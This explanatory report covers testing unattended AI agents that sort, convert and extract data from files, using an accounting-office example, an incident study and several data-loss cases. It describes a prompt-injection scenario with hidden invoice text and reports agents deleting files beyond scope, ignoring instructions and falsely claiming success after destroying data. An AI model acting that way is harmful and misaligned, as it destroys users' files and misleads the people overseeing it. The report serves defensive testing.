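# Testing and securing AI agents that sort, convert and extract data from files unattended

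## What a background file agent does and what must be shown before it is trusted

A background file agent is an AI system that reads and changes files on a user's behalf while the user does something else. It sorts documents into folders, renames them, converts them from one format to another and copies facts from them into a table. Ordinary programs have long done such jobs by following fixed rules, such as moving every file whose name begins with "invoice". An agent works from a request in everyday language and decides what the request implies for each file. It can therefore handle files that fixed rules don't cover, but nobody can tell from a set of rules what it will do with the next file.

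The running example in this report is an agent that works overnight at a small accounting office. Each night it files 200 new documents by client, converts the Word files among them to PDF, and copies the invoice number, date and total from 60 invoices into a spreadsheet. That makes 200 placements and 180 spreadsheet cells, or 380 results, not counting the conversions. Any of them can be wrong, and nobody is watching while the agent works.

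### The agent loop

The language model at the centre of an agent produces only text or similar output. It cannot open a folder. A second program, the harness, surrounds the model, carries out the actions it requests and applies permissions. The two take turns:

1. The user, or a schedule that the user has set, supplies a request. The harness passes it to the model along with a list of available tools, such as "read a file" and "move a file".
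2. The model replies with a chosen action, for instance a call to read scan_0417.pdf.
3. The harness checks the action against its permissions. It then carries the action out, refuses it, or asks the user.
4. The harness adds the result (the text of the scan, or an error message) to the model's input, and the model chooses again.

The loop repeats until the model replies with a closing message instead of an action. If each of the 200 documents takes one read and one move, filing alone takes 400 turns. One mistake can lead to others, because each choice builds on earlier results. If the agent creates a second folder for a client at document 12, for example, it may well put that client's later documents there too. People also tend to trust the closing message too much. The same model writes it, so a claim such as "all 200 documents filed" still needs to be checked against the files on disk.

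A person can intervene at step 3. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* describes this step for Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a text terminal. The harness lets the model read and search files without approval, but shows the user an approval prompt before an action that could modify the system. The user can allow the tool once or for the rest of the session. Users can also ban a tool outright, which overrides any permission given elsewhere.

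An agent can change files through a built-in file tool or a shell command, and the shell command is harder to check for safety. A built-in tool does one narrow thing, such as writing text to a given path, so the harness can check the path before allowing the action. A shell command is a text instruction to the operating system that can run any program, including one that deletes files. GitHub warns that such a command can do anything the user's account can do, from installing software to sending data over the network. A single line can move 200 files into the right folders or erase them all, and the harness has to work out from the text which it will do.

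An agent's file tools are safer than shell commands in that they can do less, but they can also be less well contained. One common protection is a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, programs and networks the agent can reach. The local sandbox that GitHub (2026) released for Copilot in June focused on shell commands. According to *GitHub Copilot Sandboxing*, a page on a personal website, the built-in file tools run inside the agent program, outside that sandbox, so only the program's own checks restrain them.

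Some agents use neither route. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), Copilot Actions clicks, types and scrolls as a person would. Clicking "Replace" in a dialog box overwrites a file just as a command does, but a harness that handles clicks may have a harder time recognising the overwrite.

### Products from October 2025 to November 2026

Microsoft's *Making every Windows 11 PC an AI PC* (2025), published on 16 October, announced that Copilot Actions would extend beyond the web browser to files on a Windows computer. Microsoft suggested using it to sort holiday photos and extract information from PDFs, and told users they could focus on other tasks while it worked. The feature was off by default. Its rollout to Windows Insiders, volunteers who try features before general release, began on 17 November 2025 outside the European Economic Area. By then, Microsoft's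 *Copilot on Windows* (2025) had added converting files and organising the Downloads folder to the suggested uses. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) explains that the agent runs under its own account with access to a limited set of folders.

The November announcement also called the feature experimental, warned that it may make mistakes, and asked users to "monitor their work closely". This conflicts with October's invitation to get on with something else. Users cannot do both, and no one will be monitoring a job that runs at two in the morning.

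Anthropic launched Claude Cowork in January 2026. *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* (Nolan, 2026) described it as a tool for people who do not program. Anthropic's examples included reorganising downloads and turning screenshots of receipts into an expense spreadsheet, which is nearly the same as the invoice step of the nightly job. The company compared using it to leaving messages for a coworker. At launch it was a research preview for subscribers on plans of $100 or $200 a month.

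NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Takes AI Directly To PCs With New Coding Model* (2026) summarises a blog post of 7 October 2026 in which Microsoft said that Copilot, with the user's permission, would be able to consult files and recent activity on the PC, carry out actions such as organising files, and use AI models that run on the machine. These features are for Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip designed for such models.

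The demonstration that day, which Microsoft had recorded in advance, centred on tax documents. Jacob Andreou, the Microsoft executive in charge of Copilot, asked it to answer an email from an accountant. Mynavi News' *Microsoft Copilot+ PCの新機能、エージェントタスクをローカル処理* (2026) reports that an agent named Autopilot listed the papers the accountant needed, found them in three folders, renamed and compressed them, and drafted the reply. This took about a minute and, by Andreou's account, never used the cloud. Infobae reported that the agent then waited for approval before sending the reply.

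Autopilot is the Microsoft product closest to a background file agent. El Destape's *Microsoft presentó la nueva "inteligencia híbrida" para Windows* describes it as a persistent agent that keeps working while the user does other things. It was still in private testing, according to Computertrends' *Copilot toho zvládne víc, poradí si i s místními soubory*.

In November, at its Ignite conference, Microsoft showed "local file actions", which let Copilot find, rename, copy and move files. The Italian site TecnoAndroid describes a demonstration with eight PDFs in a Downloads folder. Copilot asked for consent, created a folder named "Analyst Reports" in OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage, and moved the files one at a time, listing each step beside an undo button. None of the file names contained the words "analyst report", so Copilot had to read the files to tell that they belonged together,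 a skill the nightly job also needs. The consent lasted only for that conversation and could not be made permanent, so the feature as shown needs somebody at the keyboard to start it.

None of this had reached the general public by late November 2026. Clubic's *Windows 11* reported after Ignite that Copilot Actions had been open to some Insiders outside the European Economic Area since the previous November, and that local file actions would come "soon" to Copilot+ PCs, without a timetable. It also noted that Microsoft had not explained how Copilot would handle ambiguous instructions. This matters because even "file these by client" is ambiguous when a document names two clients.

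The demonstrations show that an agent can do this kind of work, but they provide almost no evidence of how often it fails. One was a recording of a single task, and the other covered eight files, compared with 200 a night in the example. Microsoft's two 2025 announcements give no error rate, and neither do the accounts of the demonstrations in Mynavi News and TecnoAndroid.

### What unattended running removes

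A user who watches the agent work is a safeguard, because they can stop the run after seeing a dozen documents land in the wrong folder. With nobody watching, the agent would continue to 200 documents and start again the next night. Errors also do more harm the longer they go unnoticed. After two weeks, the backups may hold only the damaged version of a file, and a colleague may have prepared a tax return from a spreadsheet containing the agent's errors.

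Approval prompts don't solve this, because someone has to answer them. When an agent runs overnight, a prompt either stalls the job until someone returns or never appears because the user granted permission in advance. GitHub's tool has options that grant permission for every action at once, and GitHub strongly recommends using them only in an isolated environment. Users who run an agent unattended must decide beforehand whether to trust it, instead of judging each action with the actual file in view, and the evidence for that decision has to come from testing.

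Running an agent unattended removes a person who could notice a large failure. Even a bored user notices when a folder empties itself, and agents have already caused losses of that kind. The same user may miss smaller errors, because people click "allow" without reading and few would study 200 file moves with care. An unattended agent therefore doesn't need to match a perfectly vigilant supervisor.

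### Reliability and security

The word "safe" can refer to either reliability or security. A reliable agent produces the right result when nobody interferes, so an agent that records a total of 1,700 instead of 1,100 because a scan is faded has a reliability problem. Security means that the agent does no harm when somebody does interfere. For example, a supplier might send an invoice with a line of white text on a white background, telling the agent to copy the client folders to an outside address. If the agent does so, its security has failed.

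The attack in that example is prompt injection, in which the agent reads text in a file or page and obeys it as if the user had written it. Anthropic warned users of it when it launched Cowork. As Nolan reported, the company said that it had built defences but that agent safety was still under development across the industry, and it recommended precautions. The warning applies to the nightly job because outsiders write most of what the agent reads. The Ignite demonstration shows why the problem is difficult to avoid, since an agent must read files to sort them by their contents, and any of those files could contain someone else's instructions.

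Good results on reliability do not carry over to security, or vice versa. A tester can estimate reliability from a sample of ordinary documents, since those are what the agent will process, but the sample won't include the documents an attacker would write. An agent that misfiles one ordinary document in ten thousand may still fail every time on a document written to defeat it, and the attacker needs to send only that one. Likewise, an agent that ignores every hostile instruction may still be very bad at reading dates.

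The remedies for mistakes and attacks overlap. A sandbox that keeps the agent out of the payroll folder protects the folder from both muddled and malicious commands.

### The questions a decision must answer

*How often does it make mistakes?* Even a low error rate produces many errors at this volume. If one in a hundred of the 380 nightly results is wrong, the office gets nearly four errors a night, or about 1,400 a year. At one in a thousand, it still gets about 140 a year. A single error rate for the whole job can also mislead, because an agent may be excellent at one task, such as filing, and mediocre at another, such as conversion or extraction.

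Errors differ in how much harm they do. A contract filed in the wrong client's folder may take someone ten minutes to fix, but the harm is much greater if that client can open the folder. A destructive error is a deletion or overwrite that removes content the user wanted to keep. For example, if two clients both send a file named "statement.pdf" and the agent overwrites the first with the second, the first statement is lost. Correct placements don't make up for that loss, so a test has to count destructive errors separately.

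A silent error is a wrong result that neither the agent nor the user notices when it occurs. A wrong total in a spreadsheet looks like any other total, whereas a conversion that crashes leaves an error message. Comparing manifests taken before and after a run is enough to catch some silent errors. A manifest lists every file with its path, size and content hash, which is a short code computed from the file's contents that in practice changes whenever they change. Moving a file doesn't change its hash, so if the job is meant to keep the originals, all 200 hashes from the evening should still appear in the morning's manifest. The overwritten statement would show up as a missing hash.

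However, a manifest does not show whether a document is in the right client's folder or whether a file was converted correctly. One way to check a conversion is a round-trip test, which converts the file to another form and back, then compares the result with the original. There is no similarly mechanical test for whether a total is right, because someone has to know what the invoice says.

*Can the user reverse it?* Dry runs and staging protect the user's files before any change reaches them. In a dry run, the agent states or simulates its changes without touching the files. In staging, it does the real work but keeps the changes separate from the real files until someone accepts them. Snapshots and rollback help after the files have changed. A snapshot is a saved state of the files that the user can return to, and rollback returns the files to their state before the agent's changes.

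The answers trade off against each other. An office might tolerate several misfiled documents a week if a morning check finds them and a rollback takes a minute, but it should refuse an agent that silently destroys one contract a year. A rollback also can't undo actions already taken outside the files. If the agent miscopies a total as 1,700 and the office pays it on Thursday, a rollback on Friday restores the spreadsheet but doesn't recover the money from the supplier.

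## How agents have lost and damaged files

A test of the nightly job catches only the failures that the tester thought to look for, so testing begins with a list of what could go wrong. Past accidents belong on that list because some of them are hard to imagine in advance. One agent, for example, copied a set of legal documents and then deleted the originals. The user kept the documents in iCloud, Apple's online storage, and the agent had copied only the empty placeholders that iCloud leaves on a computer. The user lost 110 documents. That report is one of 290 that Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected and analysed. ("YOLO mode" is programmers' slang for letting an agent act without asking.)

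### A study of 290 public reports

The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) are GitHub issues, public pages where users report bugs to a program's developers. The rest come from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US government's database of security flaws (11). Zhong and colleagues left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action.

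The researchers sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits with a demonstrated method of attack, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. Their damage figures cover the 207 incidents and exploits, and their figures on causes cover all 290 reports. To label the reports, they first read 100 by hand and defined the categories, then had an AI agent label all 290. They compared the agent's labels with their own for the first 100, reviewed the others by hand and refined the definitions as they went. Reviewers can easily accept a plausible wrong label, so a gap of a few percentage points between two categories doesn't mean much.

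Agents wrote something harmful in 44% of cases, deleted something in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. The harmful writes included cutting files to zero bytes and replacing real content with placeholders or made-up data. Files damaged this way keep their names and locations, so detecting the damage requires comparing file sizes or content hashes, not just counting files.

In 42% of cases, the agent caused harm outside the project folder, where the user had set it to work. Agents damaged or exposed system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) and secrets such as passwords (13%). A tester who inspects only the folder of new documents would miss this harm, so the manifest has to cover folders the agent should not touch.

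The agents' own messages were unreliable evidence of the damage. In 68% of the reports that record how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened. In another 11%, it made false claims, such as fake test results or invented recovery steps. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. In the remaining 21%, the agent acknowledged the harm and apologised.

Users did much better. In the reports that show when the user found out, 83% noticed at once, 10% noticed later and 8% had not noticed. Security researchers reported the cases in the last group, which typically involved stolen passwords. The 83% is probably far too high for an agent that runs at night, because many of these users were at the keyboard and users who never discover a loss don't report it.

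Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% were unrecoverable, with total loss in 23% and partial loss in 17%. Another 29% took substantial effort to reverse, such as restoring from backups, and 31% were easy to reverse. The easy cases often relied on Git, which stores past versions of files and can restore one with a single command. Programmers use Git every day, but few accounting offices do, so fewer of an office's accidents might be easy to reverse.

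### What the models did wrong

Zhong and colleagues name the model as a cause in 168 of the 290 reports, failures of the harness in 218, and problems with user approval in 105. The categories overlap because one accident can have several causes.

The largest group is 130 reports of actions that didn't match what the user wanted. In 76 of them, the model pursued the wrong goal. One user asked an agent to reorganise a folder and archive any files that fitted no category, but it deleted years of teaching resources instead. Another agent deleted a directory it was supposed to rename. The same choice will arise in the nightly job whenever a document belongs to no known client, so the test set should include some of these documents.

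In 50 reports, the model identified the task correctly but acted beyond its scope. A user asked one agent to delete the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. Another searched the user's entire home directory, which holds nearly all of a person's own files, for something that should have been in the project.

In another 27 reports, the model chose a reasonable action but got the command wrong. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", but on Mac and Linux an unquoted tilde stands for the home directory, so the command deleted that instead. In another case, misplaced quotation marks caused a command to wipe a whole drive. Square brackets did the same in a third case, because PowerShell, a Windows command program, can read brackets as a search pattern. Clients choose their own file names, which may contain such characters, so a tester should include a name like "O'Brien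 & Sons [final].docx".

In 56 reports, models also failed to follow the user's explicit instructions. In 38 of these the model ignored the instruction, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of the model's working memory during a long session. Written rules for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, limited deletion to the project directory, yet over two days the agent deleted one user's personal photos from another drive.

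The remaining model-caused failures involve prompt injection, which appears in 21 reports.

### Why the reports give no error rate

The 158 incidents can't be converted into a failure rate because nobody knows how many runs went well. They would amount to one in about 630 runs if the agents had completed 100,000, and one in about 63,000 if they had completed ten million. Both figures also wrongly assume that every victim posted a report. The counts can't be used to rank the products either. The collection contains 97 reports about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 28 about Copilot, but that difference could come from how many people use each one and where they complain.

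People are also probably more likely to report losing a whole drive than finding an invoice in the wrong folder. Readers can therefore learn a lot from the collection about dramatic losses, but very little about the small, silent errors that may be the nightly job's main problem. Most of the reports also concern coding agents, which run many more shell commands than a filing job should need.

Even the culprit can be uncertain. One user in the collection had five agents running and couldn't tell which was deleting the files.

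These reports are still useful for deciding what to test. Estimating an error rate requires a fair sample, but one credible report is enough to show that a failure is possible and to justify a test for it. The three accounts below come from the users themselves. This section goes through each accident step by step because the user or the agent had taken some precaution, and it failed.

### The family photos, February 2026

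Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. He described the result in a post on X, which The Indian Express quoted at length in *‘I nearly had a heart attack’*. The agent asked for permission to delete temporary Office files, and he agreed. According to Davidov, it then tried to rename a folder and accidentally deleted it. The folder held 15 years of photos his wife had taken with her camera.

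Davidov had given permission to delete temporary files, but the photos disappeared during a separate rename. His account doesn't explain how the rename deleted them. It does suggest that reading the approval prompt carefully wouldn't have prevented the loss, since the request he approved was sensible.

His usual ways of recovering files failed. The photos weren't in the Trash, because the agent had deleted them with a terminal command. iCloud had already synchronised the new folder structure, so the photos were gone from the online copy too. His wife didn't use Time Machine, Apple's backup program, and disk recovery tools found nothing. Apple's support staff finally pointed him to an iCloud feature that keeps removed files for 30 days, and tens of thousands of files began to load.

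The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*, which relies on a single press report, dates the accident to 7 February 2026 and treats it as an allegation. It adds that Davidov later reported recovering the files. He was lucky to notice the loss straight away. An accounting office might not open last year's client folders until the next tax season, long after a 30-day limit had passed.

### The home directory, August 2026

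Sebastien Guillemot, a software developer, was tired of agents filling his disk with temporary files. These collect in /tmp, a folder for data that programs can discard. He asked Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, to give each agent its own part of /tmp and clean it up afterwards. Guillemot (2026), in *Bad news*, told the story on 26 August:

1. Fable wrote a script to detect which agents were still running, so that it wouldn't delete their files. Guillemot told it that the script seemed over-complicated.
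2. Fable began a critical review of its own design, which he hadn't requested.
3. The review twice triggered an automatic safety check, which replaced Fable with Opus 5 and then with an older model, Opus 4.8.
4. Opus 4.8 pointed out a real danger. A symbolic link, which is a small entry that points to another location, could lead a deletion out of /tmp and into valuable files.
5. It therefore wrote a "safe" delete script that was supposed to work only inside /tmp. To prove that the script would refuse anything else, it tried to delete Guillemot's home directory.
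6. The home directory disappeared. The junk in /tmp survived, along with the logs of the session.

Guillemot said the safe script didn't work. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that the safeguard correctly identified the home directory as dangerous, but the test's cleanup step then reused the variable that held the directory's path. If so, the test itself deleted the files even though the safeguard had worked. The test would have worked just as well on an empty dummy folder.

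Guillemot stopped the process too late to save the 700 GB directory. Many of his files also existed on GitHub, and Codex helped him piece together others from fragments on the disk. Tom's Hardware reports that he had no daily backup but recovered most of his data.

The article suggests that the switch to a weaker model probably contributed. It might have, but nobody has shown that Fable would have avoided the mistake, and a similar one has occurred with another company's model. In July, Willison (2026) published a statement by Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI about a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted files. OpenAI found that the model had tried to point HOME, the setting that stores the home directory's location, to a temporary folder, and had then deleted the real home directory by mistake. This happened most often when users had given Codex full access without a sandbox. The statement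 mentions no change of model, and it is stronger evidence than a user's post because OpenAI investigated the cause.

Still, an office could spend weeks testing one model and then have the harness switch to another overnight. The test results would not show how the replacement behaves.

### The 48,218 live files, September 2026

A developer whom the agent called Craig asked Claude Code to make 11 repairs to software for analysing stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, he told it to work on copies and leave the original files alone. Ten repairs went smoothly. The last required a new "mirror", a copy of the project for testing.

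The old mirror contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions that pointed back to the live project. A junction is a Windows folder that points to another folder, so a program that opens it sees the other folder's contents. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, the existing script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to clear the old mirror.

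Volny.centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* reports that the agent's script was meant to avoid following symbolic links, but a Windows junction is a different kind of link, so the script followed it. TechRadar instead reports that the script protected the junctions themselves but not the folders beneath them. The script removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds. It was supposed to delete only 7,332 of them, so the other 48,218 came from the live project.

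The deletion also destroyed most of the project's local Git data. Git still had a list of 7,221 file paths, but it no longer had the files' contents. Craig had stored his version history on the same machine as the files, and he admitted that he hadn't been using GitHub properly, which would have given him a copy elsewhere. The agent reported the damage with the words "stop and read this. I broke something," but only after the deletion had finished.

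Craig has since deleted his Reddit post, so press accounts are now the main record. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, bir geliştiricinin tüm çalışmasını sildi* notes that he did not say for certain how many files he recovered.

Zhong and colleagues had already collected a report of the same kind of accident, in which Claude Code followed junctions while removing old working copies and permanently deleted a user's Windows profile folders. Redirected folders are also common outside programming. In the OpenAI forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user who had redirected Downloads, Documents and other folders to a second drive reported losing about 240 GB from that drive. The post doesn't establish that the redirection caused the loss, but a tester should include a link to a dummy folder among the test files and check that the folder is intact after the run.

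### Damage while moving and converting files

The nightly job should rarely need to clear out test environments, but agents have also damaged files while moving and converting them, which is the job's ordinary work.

In *More deleting my files*, a post on the Cursor code editor's forum, a user describes asking an agent to move some files up one folder and update the links to them. The agent tried to rewrite the files from scratch, failed, and deleted the originals. A test that checked only file names and locations could have passed the rewritten versions, but comparing content hashes would have shown that the contents had changed.

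Conversion is riskier because it involves writing new contents. A user of Antigravity, Google's coding agent, reported in *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files* that a single command had damaged about 54 files. The command was meant to change the text in each file, but it opened the file for writing before reading it, which emptied the file immediately and left nothing to read. Many of the files were left with one blank line, and the undo function didn't restore them. The agent had reported that the program passed a check, but that check took place before the damage. For the office, this means checking the files after the agent's last action and having the agent save each PDF as a new file beside the Word original.

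Partial damage is harder to spot than an empty file. Zhong and colleagues list a report in which Google's Gemini CLI read part of a large file and then overwrote the whole file with that part. In another, Codex on Windows mishandled text encoding and garbled every character outside the basic English set. This kind of error turns the client name "Müller" into "MÃ¼ller", but a test set containing only names like Smith and Jones would not reveal it.

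Files can be damaged even when the agent only reads them. In *Agent Read tool silently zeroes out files in external repositories*, a Cursor user reported empty files in folders where the agent had made no edits. The company confirmed a known type of bug, in which the program's stored copy of a file stops matching the one on the disk and leaves a file of zero bytes. The user could restore the files from Git. The model had made no mistake, so the office has to test the whole product and retest it after each harness update.

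### Ranking the failures of the nightly job

The table below ranks failures by whether the office would notice them the next morning and whether it could reverse them. Hidden, permanent failures come first, then visible permanent losses, then hidden errors that the office can still correct.

The table is for an office that synchronises its files but keeps no separate backup, as in the photos case. A backup that the agent can't reach would make the loss of a client folder much less serious. It would help less with a hidden overwrite, because the good copy may expire before anyone looks for it.

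The ranking does not depend on how much data is lost. Losing a whole client folder is worse than losing one statement, but an empty folder gets the job stopped that morning, while a hidden overwrite can happen again every night. The ranking therefore shows where a tester has to look hardest. The public reports contain no rates, so it can't show which failures are most likely.

| Rank | Failure in the nightly job | Visible next morning? | Reversible? | Closest reported case |
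|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent obeys text in an invoice and sends client files to an outsider | No | No | Password thefts collected by Zhong and colleagues |
| 2 | The agent overwrites one client's "statement.pdf" with another's, or empties a document | No | No | The emptied files in Antigravity and Cursor |
| 3 | The agent records a wrong total and the office pays it | No | The spreadsheet, yes; the payment, perhaps not | Made-up data in place of real content |
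| 4 | The agent deletes a client folder, or follows a link into live files | Yes | Perhaps, if the online storage keeps deleted files | The photos, home directory and junction cases |
| 5 | The agent files a document under the wrong client | No | Yes, unless that client has already opened it | None among the cases above |
| 6 | A converted PDF has missing text or garbled names | No | Yes, while the Word original survives | The encoding error in Codex |
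| 7 | The job stops halfway and leaves documents unfiled | Yes | Yes | None among the cases above |

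## Checking sorted and converted files

Sorted files need two separate tests: a conservation test, which checks that every file survives unchanged, and a placement test, which checks that each file is in the right folder. An agent can pass either test and fail the other. For example, it could preserve all 200 documents but put half of them under the wrong clients, or file 199 correctly and destroy the last one.

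*InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has agents sort 36 to 60 text records into folders, and it checks whether the output is valid separately from how sensible the folders are. An output is valid only if every record appears exactly once with its content unchanged. An invalid output scores zero, however good its folders are.

### Conservation

A small script can test conservation by taking one manifest in the evening and another in the morning. The agent shouldn't do this itself, since agents often don't notice the damage they cause, and it shouldn't be able to edit the evening manifest. The script then applies a different rule to each kind of file:

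- **New documents:** all 200 evening hashes must still exist in the morning, but their paths may change.
- **Files outside the task:** every file must have the same path and the same hash as before.
- **New or changed files:** the only ones allowed are the expected PDFs and the updated invoice spreadsheet.

Suppose two clients, Adams and Brown, each send a different file named report.pdf. The agent moves both into a folder called "Annual reports", and Brown's file overwrites Adams's.

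| Manifest | Path | Size in bytes | Content hash (shortened) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | Inbox/Adams/report.pdf | 48,210 | 9c41 |
| Evening | Inbox/Brown/report.pdf | 51,877 | e7b2 |
| Morning | Annual reports/report.pdf | 51,877 | e7b2 |

The hash 9c41 has disappeared, so Adams's report is gone. Weaker checks could miss this. A search for report.pdf would still find the other report, which has the same name. A count would find one file too few, unless the agent had also created an extra file, such as an index. The agent's log might show two successful moves, because the standard move command on Mac and Linux normally replaces a file of the same name without a confirmation prompt. If the agent had renamed one file "report (2).pdf", both hashes would still be present and the test would pass.

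The agent can also overwrite a file that was in the folder before the job began. All 200 new documents then survive, and the missing hash belongs to the overwritten file, such as last year's report. The evening manifest therefore has to cover the destination folders as well as the inbox. Links and synchronised folders need extra care.

The script should also count how often each hash occurs. Identical files have the same hash, so if the agent deletes one of two copies, a list of distinct hashes would not show the loss. Losing a duplicate may be harmless, but the office should decide whether it is.

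The invoice spreadsheet needs its own check because its hash is supposed to change every night. The script can keep the evening copy and compare it with the morning version cell by cell. The old rows should be unchanged, and there should be exactly 60 new ones.

Opening and saving a Word document can change its hash without changing the text, because the file also stores details such as the time of the last save. The mismatch is still worth investigating, because an agent that is only moving the originals has no reason to save them.

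Conservation is easy to test because a script can check every file every night, without sampling or human judgement. A single missing hash with no explanation is enough to fail the run.

### Placement

Testing placement takes more work because someone who knows the clients has to write down the correct folder for each document in a sample of past documents. They should do this before seeing the agent's choices, since a plausible mistake is easy to accept. Placement accuracy is the share of sampled documents that the agent put in the correct folder. The sample size depends on how low an error rate the office wants to demonstrate.

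A single accuracy figure can hide a serious problem, so the office should also make a table of confusions, which shows where the documents that belong in each folder ended up. The example below uses invented figures for a sample of 200 documents.

| Correct folder | Agent chose Harlow Ltd | Agent chose Harlow Holdings | Agent chose Quinn Dental | Agent chose "Needs review" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
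| Harlow Ltd (80) | 79 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Harlow Holdings (20) | 9 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Quinn Dental (90) | 0 | 0 | 89 | 1 |
| Needs review (10) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

The agent got 184 documents right, or 92%. But it put only half of Harlow Holdings' documents in the correct folder and filed nine under a company with a similar name. The office could tell the agent to match company registration numbers instead of names, then test it again on new documents.

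The table also separates mistakes by how much harm they do. Of the 16 errors, three only gave a person something extra to review, while the other 13 put a document in a client's folder where it didn't belong. The office should still limit how many documents the agent may set aside, because an agent could avoid every misfiling by setting them all aside.

InfoOrgBench gives some idea of which placement errors to expect. Ou and colleagues tested 45 systems, pairing each of nine models with five harnesses, on 150 tasks. The records were sentences from meeting summaries, messages from software issue threads and excerpts from design proposals. The agents received the records and a criterion for organising them, but had to create the folders themselves.

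The scoring compares three records at a time. If two of them are closer to each other than to the third in the original hierarchy, they should also be closer in the agent's folders. The score combines the share of these relations that the agent reproduced with the share of the agent's own groupings that were correct, then subtracts a small penalty for needless folders that hold only one item. It runs from 0 to 100, but it isn't the percentage of records in the right folder.

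The best system, GPT-6.1 Sol in DeepSeek's harness, scored 83.2, and the worst scored 52.5. The models' average scores differed by about 27 points, while each harness had an average effect of under one point. An office that changes the model should therefore repeat its placement test. A harness update seems less likely to affect placement, although it can still damage files in other ways.

Agents were better at gathering related records than at assigning them to the right owner. They reassembled 96% of the design proposals, but in 596 of 1,250 outputs they kept every proposal together and put at least one under the wrong owner. At the accounting office, this would mean keeping all the pages of a tax file together but giving them to the wrong client. A test that checks only whether related documents stay together would not catch this error.

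With the meeting notes, the agents opened nearly every record, but 54% of their folders mixed notes from different meetings. They had mostly grouped the notes by topic. An agent told to file by client could make a similar mistake by putting all the invoices in one folder.

When Ou and colleagues ran one system three times with identical settings, its average score moved by at most 0.4 points, but its score on an individual task changed by an average of 5.9 points between runs. An office that tests its agent only once could easily see an unusually good or bad run for a particular client, so it should run the same sample several times.

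The nightly job should be easier than the benchmark in one respect, because the client folders already exist and most invoices name the client. The benchmark's design proposals didn't name their owners, so the agents had to work out who owned each one. The office should therefore check documents that don't name a client closely, such as a scanned receipt or the second page of a letter.

The office should also try a much simpler program on the same sample. In InfoOrgBench, a program that grouped design proposals by shared words, without a language model, scored 71.0, less than four points below the weakest agents. The office could use a script that searches each document for client names and registration numbers. If the agent barely beats it, the script is the better choice, because it can't reorganise the archive unless it is programmed to.

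### Documents that people would file differently

Even people who know the clients will disagree about some documents. A letter about a loan between two clients could reasonably go in either folder. If the answer key allows only one of them, the test will mark some sensible choices as errors. The office can deal with this before testing the agent:

1. Two people label the sample separately.
2. Where they agree, their folder is the correct answer.
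3. Where they disagree, they look for an office rule that settles the matter. If they find or invent one, they write it down and give it to the agent too.
4. If both folders remain reasonable, either counts as correct.
5. If the document doesn't contain enough information, the correct answer is "Needs review".

The order matters because people who have already seen the agent's choices may be tempted to excuse its mistakes as differences of opinion. The rate of disagreement also helps in setting a target for the agent. If two experienced employees agree on only 94% of the documents, it makes little sense to require the agent to match one of them on 99%.

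Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PaperRouter-Agent*, allowed several correct folders when they tested filing in people's own collections. Five research students each filed 20 papers with a simple system that saw the folder names, and again with an agent that could also examine the papers already in each folder. Both used the same small model, gpt-4o-mini. The measure was Recall@K:

Recall@K = (correct folders among the first K suggestions) ÷ (all correct folders for that paper)

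Recall@1 averaged 0.39 for the simple system and 0.61 for the agent. With three suggestions, the averages were 0.57 and 0.83. A paper with two correct folders can score no more than 0.5 on the first suggestion, because one suggestion can match only one of them. The nightly agent puts each document in one place, so the office should instead count a document as correct if the agent chose any acceptable folder.

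The study is too small, and its model too old, to show how well a current agent would sort files. The students also marked the system's suggestions before adding any correct folders it had missed, so the suggestions may have influenced their choices. The comparison between the two systems is more useful because it suggests that a folder's contents can explain a name that means little on its own, such as "3D".

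Some folders remain difficult even then. Whether a paper belongs in "To Read" depends on what its owner plans to do, and an office may have a folder called "Ask Maria" that works the same way. The office should either give the agent an explicit rule for such a folder or exclude the folder from the job. Zhou and colleagues also let their agent decline to judge a folder when it had too little evidence, and "Needs review" serves the same purpose here.

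### Two ways to convert a file

An agent can convert a Word file to PDF by running a converter, such as the export function in Word or LibreOffice, or by reading the text and writing a new document itself. The two methods go wrong in different ways, and the office may not be able to tell from a glance at the PDF which one the agent used.

| | The agent runs a converter | The model rewrites the content |
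|---|---|---|
| Likely losses | Formulas, comments, fonts, layout, metadata | Sentences, exact wording, names, numbers |
| Repeating the conversion | Usually gives the same result with the same version and settings | May give a different error each time |
| Most useful check | Test each feature, then repeat after an update | Compare the content of every file |

A converter copies content according to fixed rules, and it often loses information because of the new format. Saving an Excel workbook as CSV, a plain-text table, keeps the values on one sheet but discards the formulas and formatting. A PDF can show the result of a formula but can't recalculate it. If the computer lacks a font, the converter substitutes another, which may push the last line of a contract onto a new page. Metadata, such as the author's name and creation date, may also disappear or change.

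Depending on its settings, a converter may leave out a reviewer's comments or print them in the margin, and either can cause trouble. For example, an accountant who has written "is this income missing?" beside a figure probably doesn't want the client to see the comment.

When a model rewrites a document, any word or number can change. It may drop a paragraph, wrongly "correct" an accurate quotation, or turn 1,100 into 1,700. The new document can still look clean, so a person who checks only the layout won't notice.

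The office should tell the agent to use a particular converter, then check the harness's log of actions to see whether it did so for every file. If the converter fails on a damaged document, the agent may write a replacement from whatever text it can read. The office should instruct it to report the failure instead.

A script can extract the text from each Word file and its PDF and compare the two, ignoring differences in line breaks. It is also worth comparing the numbers separately, because one changed digit is easy to overlook in a long list of harmless differences. Someone should still look at a sample of the pages, since extracted text won't show problems such as a logo covering the total.

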